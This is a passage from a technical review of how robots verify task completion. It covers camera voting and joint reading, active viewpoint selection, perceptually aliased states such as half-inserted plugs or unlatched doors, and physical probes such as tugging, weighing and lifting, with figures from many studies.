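| Majority vote of three cameras | 14 | 1 | 0.820 |
| Veto by any of three cameras | 3 | 23 | 0.897 |

The majority vote hardly reduces false successes, because each view misses 40% of the failures and two views often miss the same failure by chance. The veto eliminates most false successes but nearly triples the missed successes. It suits a robot that is about to pour tea into the cup better than one that might knock the cup over by trying again.

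These figures are optimistic because real errors are not independent. If one model misreads all three images for the same reason, three cameras perform no better than one. Navasardyan and colleagues tested a majority vote among their three best models, all of which received the same images. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, at about three times the cost. A vote among views might help more because the images differ, but they did not test this.

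The third method is joint reading, in which one model receives all the images and returns a single verdict. The model can combine partial evidence, for example by using an overhead view to see that a cup is above the board and a side view to see that its base touches the board. When one view of an object is blocked, a good model can rely on the others. He found that adding views made it possible to locate hidden targets, which a model must do before it can judge them. However, nothing in the method forces the model to give a contradictory view any weight, and Gemma gave it none in the grapes example.

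Changing how the images are presented can help a little. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the UR5-Fail images to the region that shows whether the task succeeded, Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy rose from 0.828 to 0.857. The change corrected eight verdicts and made four others wrong. Cropping makes small details easier to find but adds no new angle. A designer who wants a strict veto can instead ask the model about each view separately, with a question such as "Is there a gap between the cup and the board?", and apply the veto in ordinary code.

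### Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Graesser and Xu presented in April 2026, interprets several camera views together. The model plans a robot's steps, calls other software to carry them out and checks whether they worked. Many robots have both an overhead camera and a wrist camera, and the model has to relate the two feeds at each moment and over time. In the published example, the robot has to put a blue pen into a black pen holder, and the model uses several views to determine when the task is complete.

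In Google DeepMind's own tests, ER 1.6 detected success better than its predecessor, ER 1.5, and the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash, with a single view and with several. Graesser and Xu warn that the single-view and multi-view tests contain different examples and are not comparable. The results therefore show progress between models, but not how much an additional camera helps. Measuring that would require testing the same model on the same attempts, first with one view and then with more.

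The success-detection tests ran without "agentic vision", a mode in which the model zooms into an image and runs code to measure details. On the separate task of reading instruments such as pressure gauges, this mode raised the success rate from 86% to 93%. Zooming might help a judge see whether the tip of a pen has entered the holder. It would not help with the ball in front of the box, because magnifying an image adds no information about distance.

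Gemini Robotics ER 2, the video-based successor from July 2026, is meant to catch slips, spills and misalignments during a task. Hansen and Xu report that it identified the moment of a critical event with 91.3% accuracy and a mean error of 0.96 seconds. It assigned video frames to the correct one of five progress levels 57.4% of the time. Neither figure measures how often its final verdicts are wrong. Video from a fixed camera may show the ball rolling past the box, but once the ball has stopped, later frames give no new information about its distance.

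### Moving the camera until the view is good enough

Fixed cameras have to suit every place where a task might end. A robot that can move a camera can instead look for the evidence that its current view lacks, which roboticists call active perception. Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, describe a procedure for a wheeled robot with one arm and a wrist camera. Before and after each action, the robot checks conditions such as "the cup is on the table" as follows:

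1. It takes an image and asks a vision-language model five differently worded versions of the same yes-or-no question. The majority gives a provisional answer.
2. If the five answers are consistent, it asks the model whether the view is sufficient. The prompt mentions whether the target is clearly visible, whether the relevant spatial relationships can be observed and whether the view is free from significant occlusion. If the model answers yes, the robot accepts the provisional answer.
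3. If the answers conflict or the view is insufficient, the model chooses a direction from left, right, front, behind, above and closer. The robot moves that way and takes another image.
4. The robot repeats these steps until a view passes or it has used up a fixed budget of viewpoints.

The five wordings test whether the answer depends on the phrasing, but they add no evidence about the scene because they all refer to the same image. For the ball in front of the box, a model could give the same wrong answer to all five. The main protection against a misleading angle is therefore the question about sufficiency, which works only if the same model notices that the image doesn't establish the distance. A ball in full view easily meets the criteria of being visible and unoccluded.

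The procedure also cannot return "unknown". When the budget runs out, it returns the latest majority answer as true or false, even though the view behind that answer did not pass. A completion check would be safer if it reported the outcome as unverified and asked a person to look.

On a real robot, Oloo and colleagues ran 100 trials of four household tasks, such as cutting a lemon and fetching a plate from a cluttered table. Their system completed 88% of the trials, compared with 76% for OK-Robot, which does not choose new views, and 69% for COWP. These figures measure task success, not how often the systems correctly judged whether they had succeeded. The systems also differ in other ways, such as COWP's lack of motion planning, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the extra views.

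A comparison within the same system shows the effect of viewpoint choice more clearly. The robot needed an average of 4.35 viewpoints to settle an uncertain condition when it visited a preset series of positions around the target, and fewer when the vision-language model chose the direction. In separate simulated tasks, with the camera fixed relative to the robot's base, the robot completed 66.5% of tasks when it checked conditions before and after each action, and 53.0% when it checked only afterwards. Some of the benefit of such a system therefore comes from checking more often, even without a change of viewpoint.

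### Choosing a view to verify an assembly

*INSPECT* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies verification more directly. Its system checks claims about an assembly, such as the claim that a gear sits fully in its slot. It learns where to look from recordings of people who built a gearbox while wearing smart glasses. When they turned their heads or handled the parts, they brought into view details that showed whether a step was complete.

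Not every such moment is useful for learning which camera movements help. If a person turns the gearbox over, the new view may settle the claim, but a robot that can only move its camera may be unable to reproduce that view. If the person pushes the gear further in, the claim becomes true because the assembly has changed. The system therefore filters out these cases before training. Without the filter for geometric records, it had almost ten times as many training examples but chose worse views.

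In the main test, the system started from one of six views of a real gearbox and could switch to another without first seeing the images it could choose from. Two people who did not know the system's output then judged whether the chosen image was enough to tell if the claim was true. The test had 132 trials from 22 arrangements of parts.

| Method of choosing the view | Images sufficient to decide the claim |
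|---|---|
| Keep the current view | 34.8% |
| Choose another view at random | 35.0% |
| Ask a small general vision-language model | 33.3% |
| INSPECT | 41.7% |
| Best available view | 100% |

Moving the camera at random brought almost no benefit, so any gain had to come from choosing the view well. INSPECT's improvement was about nine more trials out of 132. Every arrangement had at least one sufficient view among the six, but the system still failed to find one in more than half of the trials.

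Changing the view also did not increase the number of correct decisions that the program judging the claims made on the gearbox, even though a person could now see the answer in some of the images. This resembles the failure with the grapes, where the deciding evidence was present but the program did not use it.

Wen and colleagues did find more correct decisions in a second test, which used recordings of an angle grinder from four fixed cameras. The system looked at another view only when its first verdict was "cannot tell". Correct decisions rose from 50.6% to 54.3% of 1,068 trials. In the 82 trials in which the system took another look, it was right in 40, wrong in 29 and still undecided in 13.

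How useful those extra looks are depends on how undecided cases would otherwise be handled. If a person would otherwise examine every one, the system saved 69 examinations but introduced 29 errors, some of which may be false successes. Even a moderately accurate second look is useful if the robot would otherwise have to guess. Both tests replayed recorded images, so they do not include errors or delays from moving a real camera.

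Their results also indicate how hard it is for a judge to recognise that an image is insufficient. Of 60 test images, 20 showed a correct assembly state, 20 contradicted the claim and 20 left it open. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general model, accepted the claim for 12 of the 40 images that did not support it and recognised none of the 20 contradictions. The specially trained judge accepted the claim for one of those 40 and recognised 11 contradictions, but it confirmed 9 of the 20 correct states, compared with 13 for Qwen. A robot using the trained judge would report fewer false successes but take many unnecessary second looks.

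### Better views for grasping and other actions

Most experiments with movable cameras test whether a robot can carry out a task, not whether it can tell that the task is finished. Their gains are often larger than those for verification. In *ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to find and handle objects spread around it, some of them hidden until it opened or turned something. One control policy completed 63.0% of the tasks, but only 0.3% when it could not change its viewpoint. Li and colleagues designed all 35 tasks so that the first image would not be enough, so the drop is weak evidence about tasks where a fixed camera already has a good view.

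A robot with two arms can use one of them to move a camera. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation*, mounted a colour-and-depth camera on one real arm while the other approached small objects on a table. If the camera lost sight of the target or the gripper, the working arm paused and the observing arm searched for a view that showed both. In 50 trials with each of nine objects, the method succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 76% for a version that moved the camera only after severe occlusion and 64% for a stationary workspace camera.

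Part of the advantage came from viewing the scene from two perpendicular directions before the grasp. When Hu and colleagues removed this step, success fell to 80%. A depth camera measures distance directly, but its errors along the line of sight grow with the square of the distance, while its sideways errors grow only in proportion to the distance. In a second view at 90 degrees, the first view's line of sight runs sideways, so the camera measures that direction more accurately. The ball's shift is largest at that angle for the same reason.

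A trial counted as a success when the gripper closed within 2 centimetres of the target, which does not establish that it was holding the object, so these figures are not evidence about completion checks. The experiment supports using a second arm to get a clear view of a grasp, but it does not show how accurately a judge would interpret that view.

A clear view may not be enough for a robot to complete its task. In *Recovering the View*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles in front of a movable camera while a simulated two-armed robot was working, then measured how much more of the target was visible than if the camera had stayed still. When the obstacles appeared at unpredictable times, a large pretrained control model called π0.5 gained an average of 34.4 percentage points of visibility but completed only 4.0% of the tasks. Luo and colleagues' own policy gained nearly the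 same amount, 34.8 points, and completed 20.3%. In a block-stacking task under these conditions, every policy recovered part of the view, but none succeeded.

One reason is that a moving camera changes where everything appears in the image. In one test, Luo and colleagues gave their policy the positions of objects relative to the moving camera instead of the robot's fixed base. Visibility improved by about as much as before (33.1 points, compared with 34.6), but task success fell from 23% to 11%. A position-based completion check would have the same problem if it combined measurements from several viewpoints without converting them to a common frame of reference.

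### Time, calibration and hardware

Each new viewpoint takes time because the camera has to move and come to rest before the judge can examine another image. In the procedure by Oloo and colleagues, a rejected view can require seven queries to the model: five versions of the question, one about whether the view is sufficient, and one about where to move next. A check that rejects two views and accepts a third would need up to 20 queries. Running these one at a time, at two seconds each, would take 40 seconds, although the robot could send the five versions at the same time. A robot can limit the delay by taking extra views only at steps where a false success would cause serious problems.

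Calibration, the measurement of where each camera is and which way it points, becomes more important as the number of views grows. If the software's record of a camera's direction is off by one degree, an object a metre away appears 1.7 centimetres from its true position. A camera mounted on an arm adds errors from the arm's joints. When Hu and colleagues shifted the recorded camera position by 3 centimetres, their system still succeeded in 86% of trials, because it measured the gap between gripper and target within a single image. A version that located the two separately succeeded in only 30%. A completion check can likewise measure the distance from the cup to the edge of the shelf in one image instead of comparing positions from different cameras. A vision-language model that reads several views together does not need such exact calibration, but the images must come from the same moment,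 or a moving arm could make correct views appear to contradict each other.

The hardware for an extra view ranges from an inexpensive fixed camera to a separate robot arm. Luo and colleagues used a six-joint arm solely to carry the camera in their physical experiments. Hu and colleagues avoided that expense by using an arm the robot already had, but that arm is then unavailable for other work and may collide with the other one. Their software stopped both arms if they came within 5 centimetres of each other, and in some trials joint limits or the risk of collision ruled out the best viewpoint. If every task ends in the same place, such as a particular shelf or box, a fixed camera at right angles to the first avoids these problems and shows an error in depth from the first camera as the largest possible shift in the image.

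## Different physical states that look the same

A side camera can show whether a ball is inside a box or in front of it. It is less useful for checking a plug that has stopped a millimetre short of the end of its socket, because the contacts that should have met are inside the housing. From outside, the plug may look exactly like one that is fully inserted, which is an example of perceptual aliasing.

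### Definition and origin

Let o(s) be the reading that a sensor gives when the world is in state s. Two states are perceptually aliased for that sensor if

s₁ ≠ s₂ but o(s₁) = o(s₂)

Many aliased pairs are harmless. A cup with a chip on its far side produces the same camera image as an undamaged cup. This makes no difference if the task is to put a cup on the shelf, but it would matter if the task were to put away only undamaged cups. An aliased pair of states s₁ and s₂ can cause a wrong verdict only if g(s₁) ≠ g(s₂), where g(s) is 1 if state s meets the goal and 0 if it does not.

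The term comes from reinforcement learning research around 1990. Whitehead and Ballard used it in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (1990) for cases in which an agent's internal representation confuses different states of the world. They discussed it at greater length in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991). Their simulated agent moved coloured blocks but registered only a few features of the scene, as a string of 20 bits, and two different arrangements of blocks could produce the same string.

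They also showed the damage on a task with eight positions in a row, where the agent had to keep moving right to reach a reward. When its sensors gave the same reading at the third and sixth positions, the learning program gave both the same estimated value, which was too high for the third and too low for the sixth. At the fourth position, the agent then learned to turn back, because the third position had a higher estimated value than the fifth. The program never settled on a stable strategy.

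*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) describes aliasing as a problem that occurs when situations that look identical require different responses from the agent. Its example is a robot that can see only forward and must decide whether to back up, depending on whether a battery charger is behind it. When a robot checks whether it has completed a task, the two responses are reporting success and reporting failure.

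Researchers now often describe such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent's observations do not fully reveal the state of the world. Chung, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) used this framework in *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* to design LIBERO-Mem, a set of ten simulated robot tasks. Each task contains at least two moments when the image is the same but the task state or the correct action differs.

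### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a robot tries to insert a plug 100 times, and every attempt ends with the same image, in which the plug looks flush with its socket. The plug is fully inserted in 70 of those attempts and has stopped short in the other 30.

1. A check that uses only the image has to compute its verdict from the image.
2. The image is the same in all 100 cases, so the verdict is the same too.
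3. If the verdict is "success", the check accepts all 100 attempts, and 30% of its reports of success are false. If the verdict is "failure", it reports no false successes but rejects all 70 real ones.

Answering at random does not help. A check that accepts each attempt with probability p will accept, on average, 70p real successes and 30p failures, so 30% of its success reports are still false. Its balanced accuracy on these attempts is ½ × (p + (1 − p)) = 0.5 for any p.

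This argument holds however the check works, whether it is a one-line rule or the largest vision-language model. Zooming in, rewording the question and taking a vote among several models don't avoid the problem, because all three use the same image.

Across a mixture of images, the best possible accuracy is

Σ max(P(o, success), P(o, failure))

where the sum runs over all the possible readings o, and P(o, success) is the share of all attempts that succeed and give the reading o. In other words, the best a check can do is to learn which outcome is more common for each reading and always give that answer.

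A good overall score can hide this problem. Suppose the robot makes another 100 attempts in which the plug visibly misses the socket. An ideal check rejects all of these and accepts the earlier 100 that look inserted, so it is right in 170 cases out of 200. Its balanced accuracy is about 0.88, higher than the best average that Navasardyan and colleagues measured for any judge, but 30% of its reports of success are false.

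A better model can still be useful, because it may estimate the odds more accurately. A well-trained classifier would give the flush plug a 70% probability of success, but it couldn't identify which 30 of the 100 attempts had failed. A cut-off of 0.8, like the one in *VLAW*, would reject all 100. If the check must return yes or no, accepting them all is better only if a false success is less than about 2.3 times (70/30) as harmful as a missed success. A check that can also return "cannot tell" can request more evidence instead.

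To reduce the errors themselves, the robot needs a reading that differs between the two states. Suppose a second sensor detects 20 of the 30 failures and never rejects a real success. The remaining 80 attempts still give the same readings on both sensors, but only 10 are failures, so the share of success reports that are false falls from 30% to 12.5%.

### Differences that are present but small

Random noise makes every photograph of a scene slightly different, so in practice two physical states look the same when the difference between them changes the image less than the noise does. Suppose a plug stops 1 millimetre short, and a side camera with a focal length of 600 pixels is 50 centimetres away. The plug's edge shifts by 600 × 0.001/0.5 = 1.2 pixels in the image, or only 0.3 pixels if software then reduces the image to a quarter of its width. From 10 centimetres away, the same camera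 would record a shift of 6 pixels before the reduction.

Small differences like these are easier to deal with than exact aliasing. Cropping the original image before reducing it preserves the 1.2 pixels, which enlarging the reduced image would not restore. Averaging several pictures from the same position can also help, because averaging n images divides random noise by √n. If the software's estimate of the edge varies by 0.6 pixels from picture to picture, averaging 16 pictures cuts this to 0.15. Averaging does not remove a constant error, such as one caused by poor calibration, and it does not help if the edge that matters is inside the socket.

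The difficulty predates vision-language models. In *Improving Robot Success Detection using Static Object Data* (2019), Scalise, Thomason and colleagues had a robot drop household objects from 3 centimetres above other objects, then used a colour-and-depth camera on the arm to judge whether each had landed in or on the object below. In one case, a red-handled spoon in a red cup hardly stood out in the colour image, and its reflective metal gave noisy depth readings. The program also shrank its images from 640 by 480 pixels to 64 by 48, which turns a marble 10 pixels wide into a single pixel.

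Scalise and colleagues responded by giving the program photographs and short descriptions of the objects. On new objects, this raised the share of correct verdicts about "on" from 53% to 59% but left the share for "in" at 77%. The descriptions helped the program recognise that a small marble was in a cup, but they indicate only that a marble fits in a cup, not where this one landed. If the marble were completely hidden from the camera, the program could not distinguish a marble in the cup from one that had rolled out of view.

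A difference can also be present in an image but very faint in a model's internal description of it. *IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 12 simulated tasks with pairs of moments that look almost the same but require different next actions. In one, the robot is holding a slice of bread that it must either put in a skillet or return to a plate. Lian and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to convert each image into a list of numbers, and found the five images most similar to it. On average, 49.7% of these came from moments with a different next step, and a second model gave 51.3%. Choosing images at random would give about 50% if there were two equally common next steps. The measurement does not show whether the images lacked the information or the models failed to preserve it.

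To investigate look-alike states, a designer can photograph known successes and failures with the robot's own camera and ask a person to sort the full-resolution images. If the person can sort them but the robot's check can't, cropping the images or using a better model may solve the problem. If the person can't sort them either, a different sensor or viewpoint would probably help more.

### A catalogue of look-alike states

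The table lists common pairs in which one state meets the goal and the other does not.

| Goal met | Look-alike failure | What the reading may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plug or peg fully seated | Stopped just short, or jammed | Depth inside the hole |
| Door latched | Door closed but not latched | Position of the bolt inside the frame |
| Screw tight | Screw cross-threaded or jammed | How the threads engaged |
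| Object in an opaque container | Container empty | Contents below the rim |
| Object under a transparent cover | Object on top of the cover | Height relative to the cover |
| Correct object moved | Identical object moved, or neither | Which object is which |

Pegs and plugs are the most thoroughly studied examples. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra control a real arm using cameras, force readings and touch sensors. They counted an insertion as successful only if the connector reached its mechanical limit, and explicitly ruled out judging by its appearance on camera. By this standard, the system completed 136 of 150 insertions across 15 types of connector, but only 7 of 10 with Micro USB. That plug covered only a few pixels, and the image was too blurry to show whether it had jammed or was resting on the right surface. The gripper's fingers could also hide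 small plugs from the other cameras. These figures do not show how often the agent wrongly reported success.

The arm's position can help when the peg is out of sight. In *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation* (2025), the peg disappears from view as it enters the hole. A vision-language model compares the final image with a picture of the goal and also receives the result of a check on the arm's pose. The two checks can conflict, and the model has to resolve the disagreement. The arm's height indicates the peg's depth only if the peg has not moved in the gripper, and Shan and colleagues found that small plugs sometimes slipped and rotated between the fingertips.

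For some purposes, a plug that looks right and is deep enough may still not be inserted well enough. *PACE* (2026) requires an inserted plug or key to be mechanically stable, meaning it either stays in contact without immediately detaching or makes a working connection, depending on the object. A photograph of a plug in its socket cannot show whether current flows through it.

A door resting against its frame can look the same as a latched door because the bolt is inside the frame. *HIRE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a quarter-turn latch that could look similar in images whether it had reached its mechanical stop or still had further to turn. Some control policies stopped acting before the latch reached the stop, while others kept working on it after it had. The π0.5 model, for example, made contact with the latch in 27 of 30 trials but turned it to the stop in only 7. Poor control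 of the turning motion also contributed to these failures, so the numbers do not isolate the effect of the look-alike states.

Li and colleagues then tested what information was needed to choose correctly at these ambiguous moments. Adding the current force reading to the images helped little, but a record of earlier forces helped substantially. Once the gripper has let go, a force sensor may give the same reading whether or not the latch reached its stop, so even the camera and force sensor together may not distinguish the two states.

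With screws, the ambiguous signal is often torque, the twisting force that a screwdriver applies. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-threading as a fault in which the threads on one side of the bolt do not follow the same spiral as those on the other. A cross-threaded bolt resists turning, as a tight one does. The screwdriving rule in *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* required that the motor had stopped turning and that a pressure sensor indicated the screw had stayed in place. A screw that jammed halfway could meet both conditions.

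The resistance a robot measures while tightening a fastener may come from something else. In *Autonomous Industrial Assembly using Force, Torque, and RGB-D sensing* (2020), a robot turned a nut until the torque reached a set level. Occasionally its fingers rubbed against the plate below and produced enough torque to reach that level, so the torque reading at that moment did not show whether the nut was tight.

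Factories can separate many of these cases by measuring how far the screw has turned. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, a trade magazine, lists cross-threading among the faults that operators would miss if they measured torque alone. *PyScrew* (2025) documents a process for driving screws into plastic in which the tool turns the screw to 1,400 degrees, almost four full turns, while limiting the torque to 1.2 newton metres, and then tightens it to a target of 1.4 newton metres. A screw that jammed after one turn could end at the same torque as a good one, but it would probably reach the 1.2 limit long before 1,400 degrees.

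Containers and identical objects can make an image ambiguous even when every visible surface is clear. In two of the tasks by Chung and colleagues, a robot puts a bowl in the nearer of two identical baskets. It must then move either that basket or the empty one to the middle of the table. If the basket walls hide the bowl, the final image shows where both baskets are but not which one holds the bowl.

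Another of their tasks asks the robot to swap two identical bowls between their plates, using a spare plate as temporary storage. If it places them accurately, the final scene looks the same as the initial one. A check of the final image therefore cannot distinguish a completed swap from an attempt in which the robot did nothing, even if it compares that image with the first one. The same applies to the tasks in which the robot must lift an object and put it back three, five or seven times. As *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (2026) points out, such ambiguity does not depend on the length of a task. A long task can be easy to follow if each intermediate result shows what to do next, while a short one may require memory.

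Transparent material can leave an object's outline visible but make its distance uncertain. When Li and colleagues' robot picked up transparent objects, their surfaces corrupted the depth camera's measurements, which made it hard to grasp the objects at the right height. A clear lid on a box could cause a similar problem when a robot checks whether it has completed a task. From directly above, a strawberry on the lid can look much like one underneath it, and the depth measurements may be too unreliable to tell them apart. A camera level with the lid might easily show the difference.

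### Joint data and images in Bedi's study

In Bedi's simulated cube transfers and peg insertions, the ambiguity depended on the sensor and the task. Of the 500 attempts at each task that his joint-data rule passed, 238 transfers (47.6%) and 159 insertions (31.8%) had failed. Small random shifts in the objects' starting positions, 1.5 centimetres for the cube and 0.5 centimetres for the peg, helped cause these failures.

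He then trained two detectors for each task to find the false successes. One used 39 statistics about the speeds of the arms' 12 joints. The other used only the horizontal position, vertical position and area of the object's coloured patch in an image of the final scene. Neither had access to the simulator's record when making a prediction. Bedi tested them on 150 attempts per task that he had kept out of the training data.

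| Task | Reading | False successes caught | Real successes accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint data | 97.2% | 97.5% | 0.97 |
| Cube transfer | Final image | 98.6% | 98.7% | 0.99 |
| Peg insertion | Joint data | 64.6% | 81.4% | 0.73 |
| Peg insertion | Final image | 93.8% | 99.0% | 0.96 |

The peg insertion test set contained 48 false and 102 real successes. The joint-data detector accepted 100 attempts, 17 of them false, and the image detector accepted 104, 3 of them false. Filtering training data with these detectors would therefore reduce the share of false successes from 32% to 17% with joint data, and to about 3% with images.

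The original rule passed all 238 failed cube transfers, yet a model using joint data could identify nearly all of those in the test set. A false success can occur, then, even when the sensor data contain enough information to detect the failure. For the peg, the joint data were much less informative, but the image separated most of the cases. Aliasing therefore depends on both the sensor and the task, and it makes little sense to call either one ambiguous without naming the other.

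Bedi warns that the joint-data results are probably too good, because his simulated sensors had no noise. During the first 100 time steps of the cube transfer, one speed measure averaged 0.8598 in real successes and 0.8608 in false ones. That difference of 0.001 was about as large as the variation within each group. If both groups follow a bell curve, a cut-off on this measure alone could reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. If a real sensor added noise ten times as large as that variation, the same cut-off would reach only about 0.52, barely better than chance.

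That difference also appeared early in the attempt, probably before the cube had changed hands, so the detector may have partly recognised starting conditions that tend to lead to failure rather than the failure itself. Bedi gives another reason for its success on the cube task: failed transfers changed the weight the arm was carrying, which affected its motion. He considers these ordinary execution failures that a loose rule had mislabelled, and thinks only the insertion task really tests the difference between joint data and vision.

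The controller also affected the insertion result. It was a script that was given the peg's true position and steered towards it, so the arm's path contained information about how the peg had been shifted. A learned policy might move differently and leave more or less evidence in the joint data. Bedi used only one random seed, so the results do not show how much the scores would vary if he repeated the experiment with other seeds.

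The strong result for images comes from failures that were easy to detect. In every failed insertion, the peg ended up away from the socket, which shows in the position of a coloured patch in a clean simulated image. No peg stopped a millimetre short of the bottom, so the experiment does not show that a camera could recognise that kind of failure. It also included no failures in which the object moved in the gripper without affecting the arm. Bedi suggests creating these in future work because joint sensors might not detect them at all.

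## Using touch, movement and memory to tell look-alike states apart

When its readings do not show whether a plug has latched, a robot can pull on the cable and see what happens. Let T(s, a) be the state that results when the robot takes action a in state s. For two states with o(s₁) = o(s₂), a useful test is an action for which

o(T(s₁, a)) ≠ o(T(s₂, a))

A robot can tell a latched plug from a loose one by pulling on it, if the latched plug stays in its socket and the loose one comes out. It can also use memory. A latch that snapped shut a few seconds ago probably caused a brief jolt in the arm's force readings, so a record of those readings can distinguish the two states even if the current readings cannot.

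Roboticists use the term "interactive perception" for acting to obtain information. *Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016) argues that contact with the world creates sensory signals that would otherwise not exist. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2019) applies the idea to completion checks. It states that when a task is meant to change a hidden property, the robot has to verify the change by interacting with the object, for example by pulling on a door to make sure it is locked. LEAF-Lite, a set of instructions for AI agents from *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also guides them in physical probing.

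### A tug test in numbers

Return to the 100 plugs that all look flush with their sockets, and let 70 be latched and 30 loose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot pulls each cable with a force of 10 newtons. Of the loose plugs, 27 come out and 3 hold. Of the latched plugs, 68 hold and 2 come out. The probability that a plug is loose, given that it held, is

P(loose | holds) = P(holds | loose) × P(loose) / P(holds) = 0.10 × 0.30 / 0.71 = 0.042

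If a plug holds when tugged, the probability that it is loose falls from 30% to about 4%. A check that reports success for every plug that holds would report 71 successes, 3 of them false.

The result depends on how hard the robot tugs. A gentler tug might leave all 70 latched plugs in place but dislodge only 15 of the loose ones. A plug that held would then have an 18% chance (15/85) of being loose. A harder tug would dislodge more of the loose plugs, but also more of the latched ones.

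Repeating the same tug may add little information, because the three loose plugs that held will probably hold again if they are jammed at an angle. A push might be more informative, because a jammed plug may shift.

### Physical tests and their side effects

Lifting separates a firm grasp from one that missed the object or caught only its edge. In one task in *ContactWorld* (2026), a robot had to find and grasp an eraser inside a box that restricted its view, and an automatic lift then tested whether the grasp was stable. A grasp can survive a short lift and still fail later. In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), a robot picked up a toy octopus by its legs and ended the attempt because the grasp looked good, but the octopus slipped out as the arm rose further. Lifting can also do harm. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*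 (Wang, van Baar and colleagues) warns that a bad pick in a warehouse can open boxes or damage glasses, books and plastic packaging.

A tug distinguishes parts that have locked together from parts that merely sit in the right place. *High-speed electrical connector assembly by structured compliance in a finray-effect gripper* (2023) mentions pushing, pulling and again pushing the cable as a possible test after a robot has joined a connector. Some pull tests destroy what they measure. *The LHCb VELO Upgrade Module Construction* (2024), an account of building parts for a particle detector, describes a device that hooks a thin wire, pulls until the wire breaks and records the force. The builders attached four spare wires to each chip for this test, so it measured how well the bonding process had worked on that module, but not the strength of any wire the detector would use.

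Pressing shows whether a part has reached a hard stop. A fully inserted plug does not move, while one that stopped a millimetre short may slide in further, so pressing may also complete the insertion. Pressing on a misaligned plug, however, could bend a pin. A light touch can also measure height when a depth camera fails. In the HIRE experiments, Li and colleagues had their robot touch down along the visible outline of a transparent object before grasping it, and do something similar before placing it. The same method could show whether a strawberry is on top of a clear lid or under it, but the touch might bruise the strawberry.

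Weighing can identify an object and confirm that it has left or entered a container. Two of the top teams at the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge, a warehouse picking competition, put their containers on scales. *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (2018) describes the robot built by one of them, Team NimbRo. The year before, the team had lost track of items after picking up the wrong ones. Its new robot compared the weight that left the container with the expected weight of the item. It accepted a difference of less than 5 grams or 10% of the item's weight, and otherwise dropped the item and recorded a failure. For a 500-gram item, this rule would allow a difference of up to 50 grams, so the robot could miss a small second item picked up by accident.

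The weight check also made the robot treat successful grasps as failures. After an electrical fault the evening before one run, the team had to replace and reconfigure its control computer, and operator mistakes left the robot with the wrong item weights. The robot then discarded nearly everything it grasped. In the final, it picked up a cup made of thin wire but dropped it because of an imprecise weight reading. Weighing also slowed the work, since only one arm at a time could take items from the container without disrupting the measurement.

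*Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) reports that the winning robot used weight to correct mistakes in identifying items by camera. If the weight did not match the expected item but matched exactly one other item in the container, the robot relabelled what it was holding. If several items matched, it showed the object to a second camera. During a later day of testing, 241 of 863 grasp attempts failed, and the robot did not correct 10 of those failures by itself. In some of these cases, weight did not reveal the error because the robot had picked up a wrong item that weighed the same as the right one, or two items whose combined weight matched that of a third.

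A robot can reopen a container to see what is inside, or reopen a door to find out whether the latch had caught, but the test undoes the result. If the robot unplugs a connector to inspect it, it must plug it in again, and the second insertion may fail. Repeated use also wears the parts. According to Connector Supplier's *Testing Automotive Connectors*, the electrical resistance of a connector's contacts rises the more often it is plugged in and unplugged.

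A robot can also let go of an object and look again. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, robots compared pictures of the bin from before and after they opened the gripper. Over more than 800,000 grasp attempts, this comparison supplemented a simpler check of whether the fingers had closed completely. The simpler check worked well for large objects but could miss small or thin ones.

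Two years later, Kalashnikov and colleagues used the same comparison as the reward in reinforcement learning, with 580,000 attempts by seven robots. A grasp counted as a success if the two pictures differed by more than a set threshold. The researchers examined 28 recorded failures of their best model and found that 3 were really successes. The comparison may miss objects that change too few pixels. The researchers do not report checking the recorded successes in the same way, so the rate of false successes is unknown. One could occur if an object already in the bin rolled after the first picture was taken and before the second.

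### Using the robot's ordinary movements as tests

Many tasks already include a lift, a release and a retreat, so a robot can often test a grasp without adding a separate action. It only has to compare how the arm and the object moved. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) bases a set of checks on this comparison, using the gripper's opening, the arm's position and an estimate of the object's position.

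ProbeAct confirms a grasp only if the gripper has stopped short of fully closing and both the arm and the object have risen. In a "hard" empty grasp, the fingers close completely, while in a "soft" one, the arm rises but the object does not. Checking that the object has risen is necessary because the gripper's opening alone would suggest a successful grasp if the fingers had closed on something other than the target or stuck partly open. If the fingers suddenly close completely while the arm is carrying an object, the system registers a drop.

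A placement must meet three conditions at the same time:

- The gripper is open wider than it was while holding the object.
- The gripper is moving away from the object.
- The object's position has settled close enough to the target.

If the gripper opens too early and the object lands elsewhere, the third condition fails. If the object sticks to a finger and moves away with the arm, the second condition fails because the distance between the object and the arm does not grow.

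Zhang and colleagues estimated the object positions with a probe, a small neural network that uses the control policy's internal activity while the policy processes the camera image. They trained it on 50,000 examples for which a simulator supplied the true positions. The probe needs no extra camera, but it is limited to the views the policy already has. In 300 simulated episodes, its average error was 3.4 centimetres when the policy succeeded and more than 10 centimetres when the policy failed.

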